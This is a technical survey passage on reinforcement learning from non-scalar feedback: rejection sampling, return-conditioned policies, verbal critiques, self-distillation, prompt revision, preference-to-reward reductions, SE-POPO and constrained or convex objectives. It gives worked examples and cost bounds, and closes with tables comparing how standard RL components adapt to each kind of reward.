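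Picking the best of 32 answers requires only a ranking, so a doctor's tiers would be enough. But the share of attempts that the algorithm keeps affects how much risk the policy learns to take, as the choice of utilities does in evolution strategies. Suppose again that a policy picks the safe and the risky treatment equally often, so a quarter of patients are cured and half are unchanged. If the algorithm keeps the best quarter of attempts, it keeps only the cures, which all came from the risky treatment. If it keeps the best three quarters, two thirds of those attempts used the safe treatment, and further rounds push the policy towards always choosing it. If it keeps the best half, the policy doesn't change.

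### Keeping every success

If the feedback is only success or failure, the algorithm can keep all the successes and weight them equally. Over N attempts, the average gradient of the log-probabilities is then

(1/N) Σᵢ rᵢ ∇log π(aᵢ),

where rᵢ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. This is the score-function estimate with a 0/1 reward and no baseline, so discarding an attempt is the same as multiplying its gradient by zero. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) treats supervised fine-tuning, rejection-sampling fine-tuning, DPO, PPO and GRPO in this way, as gradients that differ in their data and their coefficients. Without the filter, every coefficient would be 1 and the policy would learn nothing on average from its own samples, because the scores average to zero.

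Engineers usually divide by the number of successes instead of by N. The average gradient is then ∇J/J, where J is the probability of success. For a single prompt, this only makes the step longer. But if the dataset contains the same number of successes for every prompt, ∇J for a prompt with a 1% success rate gets 50 times as much weight as ∇J for one with a 50% rate.

Training on successful examples matches policy gradient exactly only for the first step on each batch. If training continues until the policy picks each action as often as it appears among the successes, each action's new probability is proportional to its old probability times its chance of success. Suppose action A succeeds 60% of the time and action B 40%. A policy that starts by choosing each half the time will pick A 60% of the time after one round, 69% after two and 77% after three.

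Rejection sampling is wasteful because failed attempts contribute nothing to training. Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* that rejection sampling did worse than otherwise similar methods that used a baseline, on both logic puzzles and mathematics.

The filter can also work on single steps. In *Policy Improvement using Language Feedback Models* (2024), a large language model reads a record of an agent's behaviour and identifies the productive actions. A smaller model learns to make the same judgments, and the agent learns to imitate the actions that the smaller model labels productive. The feedback starts as text, but the policy's training uses only a yes-or-no label for each action.

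### Asking for a result

Schmidhuber (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning Upside Down*, proposed training on all of the agent's attempts, instead of filtering most of them out, and giving the network the outcome of each one. The network receives the state and a command, such as "get 10 points within 50 steps", and outputs an action. To create training examples, the algorithm takes any stretch of a past episode, adds up its rewards, and uses the total as the command, much as hindsight relabelling does with goals. A trial of 1,000 steps yields about half a million examples. After training, the user gives a more ambitious command and relies on the network to generalise.

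*Decision Transformer* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2021) applied this idea to recorded data. Its transformer reads past states and actions, together with the return still to come, and predicts the next action. If the user asks for 100 points and the agent earns 10, the request becomes 90. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports that Decision Transformer scored 267.5 on the Atari game Breakout, compared with 211.1 for Conservative Q-Learning (CQL), a standard method for recorded data that does estimate values.

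The network never averages or scales the command, so the command only has to distinguish one outcome from another. It can be a symbol for a tier, with no numerical size, a vector supplied as several inputs, or a sentence placed before the prompt. *OpenRLHF* (2024) describes a method that uses a vector, SteerLM, in which a language model trains on answers with scores for several qualities and the user later sets those scores.

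This removes one limitation of linear weights. In the example of pain and nausea, no weighting selects drug C, which relieves 40% of each. A network trained on all three drugs will pick C if the user asks for (0.4, 0.4), but the user has to know that this result is available. If the user asks for complete relief of both, which no drug provides, the training data don't determine what the network will do.

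### Mistaking luck for a good choice

Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, work out what such a network learns from unlimited data. If β is the policy that produced the data and g is the result in the command, the network learns

π(a | s, g) = β(a | s) P(g | s, a) / P(g | s).

These are the actions that usually came before g, which may not be the actions most likely to bring g about.

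Suppose an operation cures every patient, while a drug cures half and makes the other half worse. A hospital has records of 100 patients who had the operation and 100 who had the drug. Of the 150 cured patients, 50 took the drug, so a network trained on these records and given the command "cured" prescribes the drug a third of the time. It cures 83% of patients, although the operation would cure them all. More records of the same kind wouldn't help. If the hospital had given the drug to 90% of its patients, the network would prescribe it 82% of the time and cure only 59%.

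As with hindsight relabelling, the drug's failures end up under a different command, "worse", and never count against it. *You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) gives a numerical example. One action always earns 1, a second earns 1 or loses 6 with equal probability, and a third never earns exactly 1. When the user asks for a return of 1, the policy chooses the second action a third of the time and averages −0.17.

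Asking for the highest return in the data can be even worse. Suppose one action always earns 0.9, and another earns 1 with probability 10% and otherwise nothing. Asking for 1 makes the policy always choose the second action, which earns 0.1 on average. Asking for 0.9 would fix this, but Brandfonbrener and colleagues also construct a problem in which no requested return leads to the best policy.

Imitating successes has the same bias after one round, but more rounds with fresh data can correct it. In the hospital example, the odds of choosing the operation double each time the policy chooses treatments for new patients and is trained to imitate the ones that cured them, going from 1:1 to 2:1, 4:1 and 8:1. A network trained only once, on old records, doesn't get this correction.

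This problem is hard to see on the standard benchmarks. Paster and colleagues point out that Atari games and simulated robots involve little or no chance, so a successful sequence of actions usually works again when repeated. They prove that a policy can reliably meet a request only if knowing that an episode met it gives no information about how chance events turned out. Their method, ESPER, groups episodes so that knowing an episode's group gives no information about those events. It then labels each episode with its group's average return and trains the policy on those labels. In the hospital example, the groups would be the patients who had the operation and the patients who took the drug, with cure rates of 100% and 50%.

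| Task (the maximum is 1) | Conditioning on return | CQL | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four, random opponent moves | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| The puzzle game 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

ESPER averages returns, so it again needs numerical rewards. If outcomes were sorted into tiers instead, an engineer could label each group with the share of patients in each tier, but the user would then have to decide what chance of each tier to ask for.

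Return-conditioned policies learn from whole episodes, so unlike Q-learning, they generally can't combine the good first half of one episode with the good second half of another. This limits them even when nothing is random. Brandfonbrener and colleagues describe a deterministic problem in which finding the better first action takes on the order of 10^(H/2) episodes, where H is the episode's length, or roughly ten billion episodes for 20 steps.

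### Written critiques as input

Chance matters less when a language model answers a mathematical problem, because the answer is already right or wrong once the model has written it. Bad reasoning can still receive praise if the model guesses correctly or the judge is careless.

In *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards*, Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write answers that fit a given critique. Qwen2.5-7B answered problems, GPT-5-nano critiqued each answer, and Qwen learned to produce the answer from the problem and the critique. In a second stage, Qwen answered problems with favourable critiques in its prompts, GPT-5-nano critiqued those answers, and Qwen trained on the answers paired with their new critiques. A bad answer therefore became an example of what earns a bad critique. At test time, the prompt included a favourable critique.

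| Training | Average accuracy on five mathematics tests |
|---|---|
| None | 27.0% |
| Rejection-sampling fine-tuning | 30.4% |
| Critiques, first stage only | 28.8% |
| Critiques, both stages | 38.7% |
| GRPO | 38.4% |

The model clearly learned to use the critiques. On MATH-500 it scored 68.5% with a fully positive critique in the prompt and 17.1% with a fully negative one. The critique method's lead over GRPO is too small to be meaningful, and it reached only 35.3% with smaller batches of prompts. Still, it matched GRPO with a plain prediction loss, which is a good result.

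Luo and colleagues did use scores elsewhere. They collected the favourable critiques using a number that GPT-5-nano also gave each answer. For the first stage, they dropped problems on which the answers were all correct or all wrong, and picked one correct and one wrong answer to each remaining problem. The paper's claim to need no verifier or data filtering is therefore too strong. The researchers also had to remove critiques that mentioned length, because asking for concise answers made the answers shorter and shorter and destabilised training. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that models trained on full critiques may learn to follow even wrong ones.

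### Learning from one's own corrections

A model can often fix an answer after reading what was wrong with it. Self-distillation trains the model to do as well without the feedback. In *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026) give the model feedback on its answer, such as an error message from a program, and recompute the probability of each token in that answer. They then train the model to match these probabilities from the prompt alone.

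This is a prediction loss, but its gradient turns out to be a policy gradient. Each possible next token has the advantage

log [π(token | prompt, feedback) / π(token | prompt)].

If the feedback raises a token's probability from 0.1 to 0.4, the advantage is ln(0.4/0.1) ≈ 1.39. So a number still multiplies the gradient, although nobody supplied it as a reward. Its value depends on how well the model uses the feedback.

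On 131 recent programming problems from LiveCodeBench, Qwen3-8B reached 48.8% with this method and 41.2% with GRPO, a difference of about ten problems. Fine-tuning the model on the successful answers it had written with feedback gave 42.7%. Small models benefited less, and a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters did worse with this method than with GRPO. The method also relied on a pass-or-fail score to find the model's own successful solutions. In a shorter comparison, training with only the program's output as feedback reached 39.9%, and adding one of these solutions raised this to 48.3%.

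Song and colleagues have the model write a second answer after reading a critique. One of their methods trains the model to produce the second answer from the original prompt alone. It weights each second answer by its reward minus the average reward of the first answers. If a quarter of the first answers and all of the second answers are correct, each second answer gets a weight of 0.75. GRPO would subtract the second answers' own average instead, which would make every weight zero. Their other method adds a loss for predicting the critique. That loss doesn't use rewards, but it is trained alongside ordinary reinforcement learning, which does.

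| Test | GRPO | Imitating second answers | Predicting critiques |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves (logic puzzles) | 37.3% | 80.2% | 88.0% |
| MATH-500 | 52.6% | 54.8% | 56.7% |
| AIME 2024 | 5.8% | 8.8% | 8.3% |

The gains are large on puzzles and modest in mathematics. Replacing the critiques with only "correct" or "incorrect" made the first method worse, so the content of the critiques helps. However, the critic had 235 billion parameters and the learner 8 billion, so some of the improvement may come from knowledge transferred from the critic.

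### Revising the prompt

*GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) improves a network's instructions rather than its weights, so it doesn't need backpropagation. It runs a prompt on a few tasks. A language model then reads the transcripts and the evaluator's comments and writes a revised prompt. If the revision has a higher average score on those tasks, GEPA adds it to a pool and scores it on a validation set. GEPA randomly picks the next prompt to revise from those with the best score on at least one validation task, with a higher chance for prompts that lead on more tasks. At the end, it returns the prompt with the highest average validation score.

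With Qwen3-8B, GEPA averaged 54.9% on six benchmarks, compared with 48.9% for GRPO and 45.2% for the original prompts. GEPA used an average of about 3,900 attempts per benchmark, while GRPO used 24,000. GRPO did better on AIME 2025, scoring 38% to GEPA's 32%. It might also have improved with more training, since Agrawal and colleagues note that other researchers give it up to hundreds of thousands of attempts.

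GEPA uses most of its attempts to score prompts rather than to produce comments to learn from. Ranking the prompts is enough to find the best one for a single task, but averaging results across tasks requires numerical scores. On four of the benchmarks, GEPA averaged 61.3% when it chose among the leading prompts, compared with 54.9% when it always revised the prompt with the best overall score.

Feedback Descent, a related method, also revises text but uses pairwise comparisons to decide what to keep. In tests by Song and colleagues, it scored 8.25 out of 10 for story writing, ahead of GRPO's 6.83. It solved 5.5% of the Knights and Knaves puzzles, slightly fewer than the untrained model.

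## Using existing scalar-reward algorithms for other reward structures

Changing an algorithm to suit a new kind of reward usually means retesting it and proving its guarantees again. A reduction avoids much of that work by putting a wrapper around an unchanged scalar-reward algorithm. The wrapper turns the available feedback into numbers, the algorithm learns from them as usual, and a proof shows that the resulting policy also solves the original problem.

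### From comparisons to rewards

Wang and colleagues designed a wrapper for comparisons, the Preference-to-Reward Interface (P2R). It begins with a set of candidate reward functions, one of which must be the true one, and runs a random policy once to get a reference episode, τ₀. Whenever the learner finishes an episode τ and needs a reward for it, P2R goes through these steps:

1. If it has scored τ before, it returns the same score.
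2. Otherwise, it computes r(τ) − r(τ₀) under every remaining candidate r. If the results all lie within 2ε₀ of each other, where ε₀ is a small tolerance, it returns any one of them, and nobody has to look at the episode.
3. If the candidates disagree by more than that, people compare τ with τ₀ m times. P2R converts the share who prefer τ into a reward gap, using the inverse of the link function, and returns the gap as the score.
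4. It then removes every candidate whose squared errors on the compared episodes add up to more than ε₀²/4.

Suppose τ₀ ended with an unchanged patient, and the candidates put a cure 1, 2 or 3 points above that. With ε₀ = 0.25, these values differ enough that people have to compare the first episode that ends in a cure with τ₀. If 88% prefer the cure, the logistic link gives a gap of 1.99. This leaves only the 2-point candidate, and later cures get their reward without human effort.

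The scores are relative to τ₀, so they differ from the true rewards by a constant. This is harmless if the learner gets one reward per episode, or if all episodes have the same length, as the paper assumes.

There are simpler ways than P2R to turn comparisons into rewards, but they have drawbacks. An engineer could have people judge every episode, but their workload would then grow with the length of training, and the learner would have to keep stopping for answers. Another option is to fit a complete reward function in advance. This requires episodes that cover the environment well, and Wang and colleagues point out that collecting those can be as hard as the original problem. P2R doesn't need these episodes in advance because the learner does the exploring.

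### What the comparisons cost

Theorem 4 in the same paper gives the price. Suppose a learner can find a policy within ε of the best in C episodes, even if every reward is wrong by up to g. With P2R it still needs only C episodes, plus a number of comparisons that is at most of the order of

d²/(α²g²),

up to logarithms. Here d measures how many episodes people may have to judge before the candidates agree on the rest, and α is the smallest slope of the link function. The theorem assumes that the link is known and that α is above zero, since otherwise comparisons may not determine the best policy at all.

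For an environment with S states, A actions and H steps per episode, where people compare single steps, Proposition 5 gives

- H³SA/ε² episodes, and
- H²S²A²/(α²ε²) comparisons.

With 20 states, two actions, ten steps and ε = 0.1, the bounds come to 4 million episodes and 16 million/α² comparisons, ignoring constants and logarithms. If each step's reward lies between 0 and 1 and the link is logistic, 1/α² is about 26, so the second bound is roughly 400 million comparisons, or 100 per episode. P2R needs fewer comparisons when the reward is much simpler than the environment. If the reward in this example depended on only three quantities, about 2 million comparisons would be enough, and adding more states wouldn't raise that number.

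The phrase "small or no extra costs" in the paper's abstract is true of the number of episodes but often not of the number of comparisons. The problem is worst when people compare whole episodes, because returns can be much further apart than single-step rewards.

| Largest gap in return | Share who prefer the better episode | 1/α² |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.1% | 26 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 23,000 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 485 million |

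Under the logistic link, 1/α² grows roughly as e^(2R), where R is the largest gap. The proof somewhat overstates the number of comparisons needed, because it uses an inequality that doesn't account for how little nearly unanimous votes vary. Measuring a gap of 10 to within a standard error of 0.5 takes about 88,000 comparisons, enough for about four people to vote for the worse episode. But that number still grows exponentially, as e^R. Wang and colleagues acknowledge the exponential growth in their conclusion and conjecture that a finer analysis could reduce it.

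Requiring the learner to tolerate errors can also increase the number of comparisons. Simple tabular algorithms tolerate errors of about ε/H. Any other algorithm can be converted into one that tolerates errors of 1/C, where C is the number of episodes it needs, but the number of comparisons then grows with C². For a learner that needs 100,000 episodes, this alone multiplies the number of comparisons by 10 billion.

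P2R also has to track every candidate reward function, which is impossible when the candidates are all the functions a large network can represent. In practice, engineers fit a single reward model, which supplies rewards in place of the environment, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains. This is the same idea as P2R, and it works well enough to be standard for language models, but Theorem 4 doesn't cover it.

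### Choosing a better opponent

Many of the votes are needed because good episodes are compared with a bad one. Suppose two episodes have rewards of 8 and 9. Against an opponent with a reward of 0, they win 99.97% and 99.99% of the time, so finding out which is better takes tens of thousands of votes. Against an opponent with a reward of 8, they win 50% and 73% of the time, and a few dozen votes are enough. P2R compares every episode with one from a random policy, which is likely to be a weak opponent once the learner has improved.

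*Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (Chen, Chen et al., 2025) used this observation to remove the exponential factor. Its algorithm, SE-POPO, trains a language model against a fixed opponent, then makes the trained model the new opponent, and repeats this about R times. During each stage, it adds an exploration bonus to the DPO loss. This bonus is based on the estimated chance of beating the opponent, instead of the estimated rewards used in earlier methods. Each stage improves the reward by at least a constant amount until the opponent is good enough for informative comparisons.

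They prove that the number of comparisons grows at most as R⁷/ε², for a fixed number of features and up to logarithms. This settles the open question of whether exponential growth is unavoidable, as earlier researchers had conjectured it might be. The practical benefit is less clear. At R = 10, R⁷ is 10 million and e^R is only 22,000. Ignoring constants, the new bound is lower than e^R only when R is above about 21, and at R = 21 people would prefer the worst answer to the best about once in a billion comparisons.

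The experiments trained Llama-3-8B for three rounds, using a reward model in place of people. On new prompts, SE-POPO had a win rate of 73.3%, compared with 73.0% for XPO, which uses a reward-based bonus, and 72.4% for DPO without a bonus. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a public chat benchmark, SE-POPO scored 40.1, XPO 38.2 and DPO 36.1. These leads are small, and the models trained with a bonus produced slightly longer answers than the DPO model.

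A separate test supports the point about opponents more directly. Chen and colleagues ran DPO with both answers from the current model, and then with one of the two from the starting model. After two rounds, the win rates against the starting model were nearly equal, at 87.0% and 86.8%, but the average reward was −3.35 in the first case and −4.09 in the second. Comparisons with the starting model had taught the policy to beat that model and little else. (The averages printed for the third round appear to be swapped, because they contradict the paper's text and its main results.)

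SE-POPO changes the DPO loss rather than wrapping an unchanged learner, and its proof covers only single answers to single prompts. For longer episodes, *Thompson Sampling in Online RLHF with General Function Approximation* (2025) still includes constants that measure how hard it is to infer rewards from preferences. By 2026, optimising win probabilities had become a separate line of work, according to *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026).

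Exploration bonuses may not be necessary. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) analyses an agent that just samples from the best policy under its current estimates, which avoids the heavy computation that bonuses usually require. *When Greedy Sampling Explores* (2026) strengthens that analysis, but its bound for Bradley-Terry comparisons contains a factor of e^(2η), where η grows as the drift penalty weakens.

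### Two learners in a game

A reward model can represent only transitive preferences, and *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) gives this as the reason for treating preference learning as a game. Wang and colleagues' second reduction turns learning from arbitrary preferences into a two-player game. Each player acts in an independent copy of the environment and can't see what happens in the other copy. At the end, player 1's payoff is the probability that a person prefers player 1's episode to player 2's, and player 2's payoff is one minus that probability. By Proposition 11, both policies are von Neumann winners at a Nash equilibrium of this game.

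If people judge only the final state, such as the patient's condition at discharge, two copies of an existing algorithm can play this game. After each pair of episodes, a person compares the two final states. The copy that reached the preferred state receives a reward of 1 on the last step, and the other receives 0. Neither receives a reward on earlier steps.

Theorem 12 says how long this takes. An algorithm's regret is the extra reward that the best fixed policy would have earned over the same episodes. If regret after K episodes is at most bK^(1−c), for constants b and c, then

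K = (4b/ε)^(1/c)

episodes are enough to get within ε of a von Neumann winner. For the environment with 20 states, that comes to about 80 million episodes, with one comparison each. Unlike P2R's bill, this figure doesn't contain α, because the learners maximise wins and never convert votes into reward gaps. But the goal is different as well, since a win probability ignores how bad the losing outcomes are.

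Theorem 12 also needs algorithms whose regret stays low even when an adversary picks the rewards, because each player's rewards change as the opponent changes. Most convergence proofs for ordinary algorithms assume fixed rewards. Suitable algorithms exist for small environments and for large ones with a suitable linear structure, but for the latter, the best result cited in the paper requires a number of episodes proportional to 1/ε⁷ for error ε, so halving the error takes 128 times as many. If people judge whole episodes, Wang and colleagues have to adapt a specialised algorithm instead of reusing one unchanged. They leave open whether a single ordinary learner could be enough.

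### Limits as a series of scalar problems

Miryoosefi, Brantley and colleagues (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning with Convex Constraints*, developed a reduction for vector-valued rewards. The designer specifies a target set for the vector of expected returns, such as "at least 0.4 pain relief and at least 0.4 nausea relief". The set must be convex, which means that it contains every weighted average of its members. Their algorithm, ApproPO, repeats three steps:

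1. Choose a weight for each component, with more weight on those that have been furthest from the target.
2. Give an ordinary learner the weighted sum as its reward, and let it find a good policy.
3. Measure that policy's average vector and use it to update the weights.

In the drug example, the learner might first find drug A, which relieves only pain. The weight then moves to nausea, and the learner finds drug B. Neither policy meets the target alone, but choosing between them at random gives (0.5, 0.5), which does. ApproPO returns this kind of mixture, picking one of its saved policies at random before each episode. The Lagrangian method described earlier also changes its weights during training and may circle a solution without converging on it. Averaging over all the policies solves that problem.

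Theorem 3.3 bounds the distance between the mixture's average vector and the target set. If the set is reachable, the measurements are exact and each step's vector has length at most B, then after T rounds the distance is at most

B/((1 − γ)√T) + ε₀,

where ε₀ is now the learner's error on each scalar problem. With B = 1 and γ = 0.99, returns can be as large as 100, and bringing the first term down to 1 takes 10,000 rounds, each a complete reinforcement learning problem. The learner's own error doesn't shrink with more rounds.

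In practice, Miryoosefi and colleagues avoid much of this work by keeping all earlier policies. They reuse one if it already does well enough under the new weights, and otherwise start training from the best of them. They tested ApproPO on a small grid where a rover has to reach a goal without hitting rocks. They trained the rover with A2C, using the same settings as in RCPO, an existing Lagrangian method, and tuned only the learning rate for the weights. Both methods kept the probability of a crash below the limit of 0.2 and reached similar rewards after about 8,000 steps. ApproPO could also make the rover spread its visits over part of the grid, a requirement that can't be expressed in RCPO. The policy network had only 8,704 parameters, so the experiment is weak evidence about large networks.

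The same approach can approximate a strict priority, such as safety over comfort. A designer could first find the highest achievable safety, then maximise comfort while requiring nearly that much safety. Miryoosefi and colleagues describe a binary search for maximising one quantity subject to limits on others, and this search can reuse the saved policies.

### Rewards that change during training

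Some goals depend on how often the agent visits each state. For example, a cleaning robot might need to divide its time equally between two rooms. No fixed reward for being in a room can produce this behaviour, just as no fixed weights could produce an even split between drugs A and B.

*Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs* (Zahavy et al., 2021) solves such problems by changing the reward as the agent learns. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the standard model of an environment.) Let x list how often the policy takes each action in each state, and let f(x) be a convex function to minimise. In each round, the reward for a state and action is minus the slope of f with respect to the matching entry of x, evaluated at the average of x over all rounds so far.

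For the robot, f can be Σ x log x, which is lowest when the visits are spread evenly. If the robot has spent 80% of its time in the first room, then up to an added constant, the reward is −log 0.8 = 0.22 in that room and −log 0.2 = 1.61 in the second. An ordinary learner trained on these rewards visits the second room more often, which brings the average closer to equal. The same method works for imitating an expert, where f is the distance between the agent's visits and the expert's.

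Zahavy and colleagues state that any algorithm that solves the standard problem can serve as the learner. Their theorem supports this for learners that solve each round's problem almost completely, which requires on the order of 1/ε³ samples. A learner that makes only one update per round could need as few as the order of 1/ε², but they prove this only for UCRL2, cite a similar result for another algorithm, and conjecture that it holds more widely. Both figures assume exact knowledge of how often each policy visits each state, which the wrapper would have to estimate in practice.

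The paper calls its recipe for deep networks heuristic. One difficulty is that the guarantee is for a mixture of all the policies. Running that mixture would require storing many networks, because averaging the parameters of two networks doesn't generally average their behaviour.

### What carries over

The tables below cover the standard parts of a deep reinforcement learning system. Infinite rewards don't have a column, because infinity minus infinity is undefined and any component that does arithmetic with them breaks. Strict priorities can express many of the same goals with two real-valued rewards. The row on convergence covers idealised learners, often with finitely many states, and the last row gives the evidence from trained networks.

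| Component | Tiers | Comparisons | Sparse or binary rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network and optimiser | Unchanged for GOPO. Ordinal DQN needs one output per tier. | Unchanged. A reward model or the DPO loss supplies a number to differentiate. | Unchanged, since the rewards are ordinary numbers. |
| Sampling | Unchanged for GOPO, which ranks the groups that GRPO already samples. | Needs adapting. Episodes must come in pairs, preferably of similar quality. | Needs adapting. Groups with identical results give GRPO no signal. |
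| Clipping | Unchanged, because it limits probabilities and not rewards. | Unchanged with a reward model. DPO doesn't use it. | Unchanged, for the same reason as with tiers. |
| Baseline | Fails on raw tiers, which have no average. GOPO's rank scores already average zero. | Unchanged with a reward model. Averaging within a prompt also removes that prompt's arbitrary zero. | Unchanged, but every advantage is zero if all results are equal. |
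| Critic and Bellman update | Needs adapting. Zap and colleagues predict a count for each tier. | Unchanged if a reward model scores each step. Fails for circular preferences, which no single value can represent. | Unchanged, but there is nothing to learn from until the first success. |
| Replay of old data | Unchanged in ordinal DQN. Ranks within a group go out of date as the policy changes. | Needs adapting. Old episodes need new scores when the reward model changes. | Unchanged. Relabelling goals can make failures useful. |
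| Exploration | Random actions work. A numerical bonus can't be added to a tier. | Needs adapting if rewards are far apart. A bonus can use win probabilities. | Random actions often fail, as in the chain of 20 choices. |
| Tuned settings | Need checking. GOPO's advantages are about 31% larger than GRPO's in groups of eight. | Need checking. More consistent annotators increase the fitted rewards and weaken the drift penalty. | Need checking. Harder prompts call for more answers per group. |
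| Convergence theory | Fails for GOPO in general, because its objective changes with the policy. Quantile methods have their own proofs. | Carries over through P2R if the link is known and the learner tolerates errors. | Carries over, but learning time can grow exponentially with the length of the task. |
| Largest tests | Language models with up to 8 billion parameters (GOPO). | Standard for large language models, including Llama 2. | A language model with 32 billion parameters (DAPO). |

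| Component | Vectors | Strict priorities |
|---|---|---|
| Network and optimiser | Unchanged for a fixed weighted sum. Otherwise the algorithm must combine several gradients. | Needs adapting. Projection keeps the step for comfort from reducing safety. |
| Sampling | Unchanged. One episode provides every component. | Unchanged, but rare disasters take many episodes to measure. |
| Clipping | Unchanged once the components form one advantage. | Unchanged in lexicographic PPO, but it does nothing to protect the priority. |
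| Baseline | Unchanged for a weighted sum. GDPO standardises each component separately. | Needs adapting. Standardising a combined reward cancels a large weight on safety. |
| Critic and Bellman update | Unchanged for linear weights. Fails for nonlinear scores unless the state records past rewards. | Needs adapting. Separate critics and staged choices work, but thresholds can fail. |
| Replay of old data | Unchanged, and more useful, because new weights can rescore old steps. | Unchanged if the data keep the two rewards apart. |
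| Exploration | Needs adapting if users can change the weights, since the agent must try behaviour that suits each of them. | Needs adapting. Random actions can violate the first priority during training. |
| Tuned settings | Mostly unchanged for A2C inside ApproPO, apart from a new learning rate for the weights. | Need additions, such as a tolerance or the angle of a projected step. |
| Convergence theory | Carries over for linear weights, and for convex goals if the result can be a mixture of policies. | Carries over in part. Lexicographic Q-learning needs finitely many states and a small enough tolerance. |
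| Largest tests | Language models with 7 billion parameters (GDPO). | Mazes, simple control tasks and a driving simulator. |
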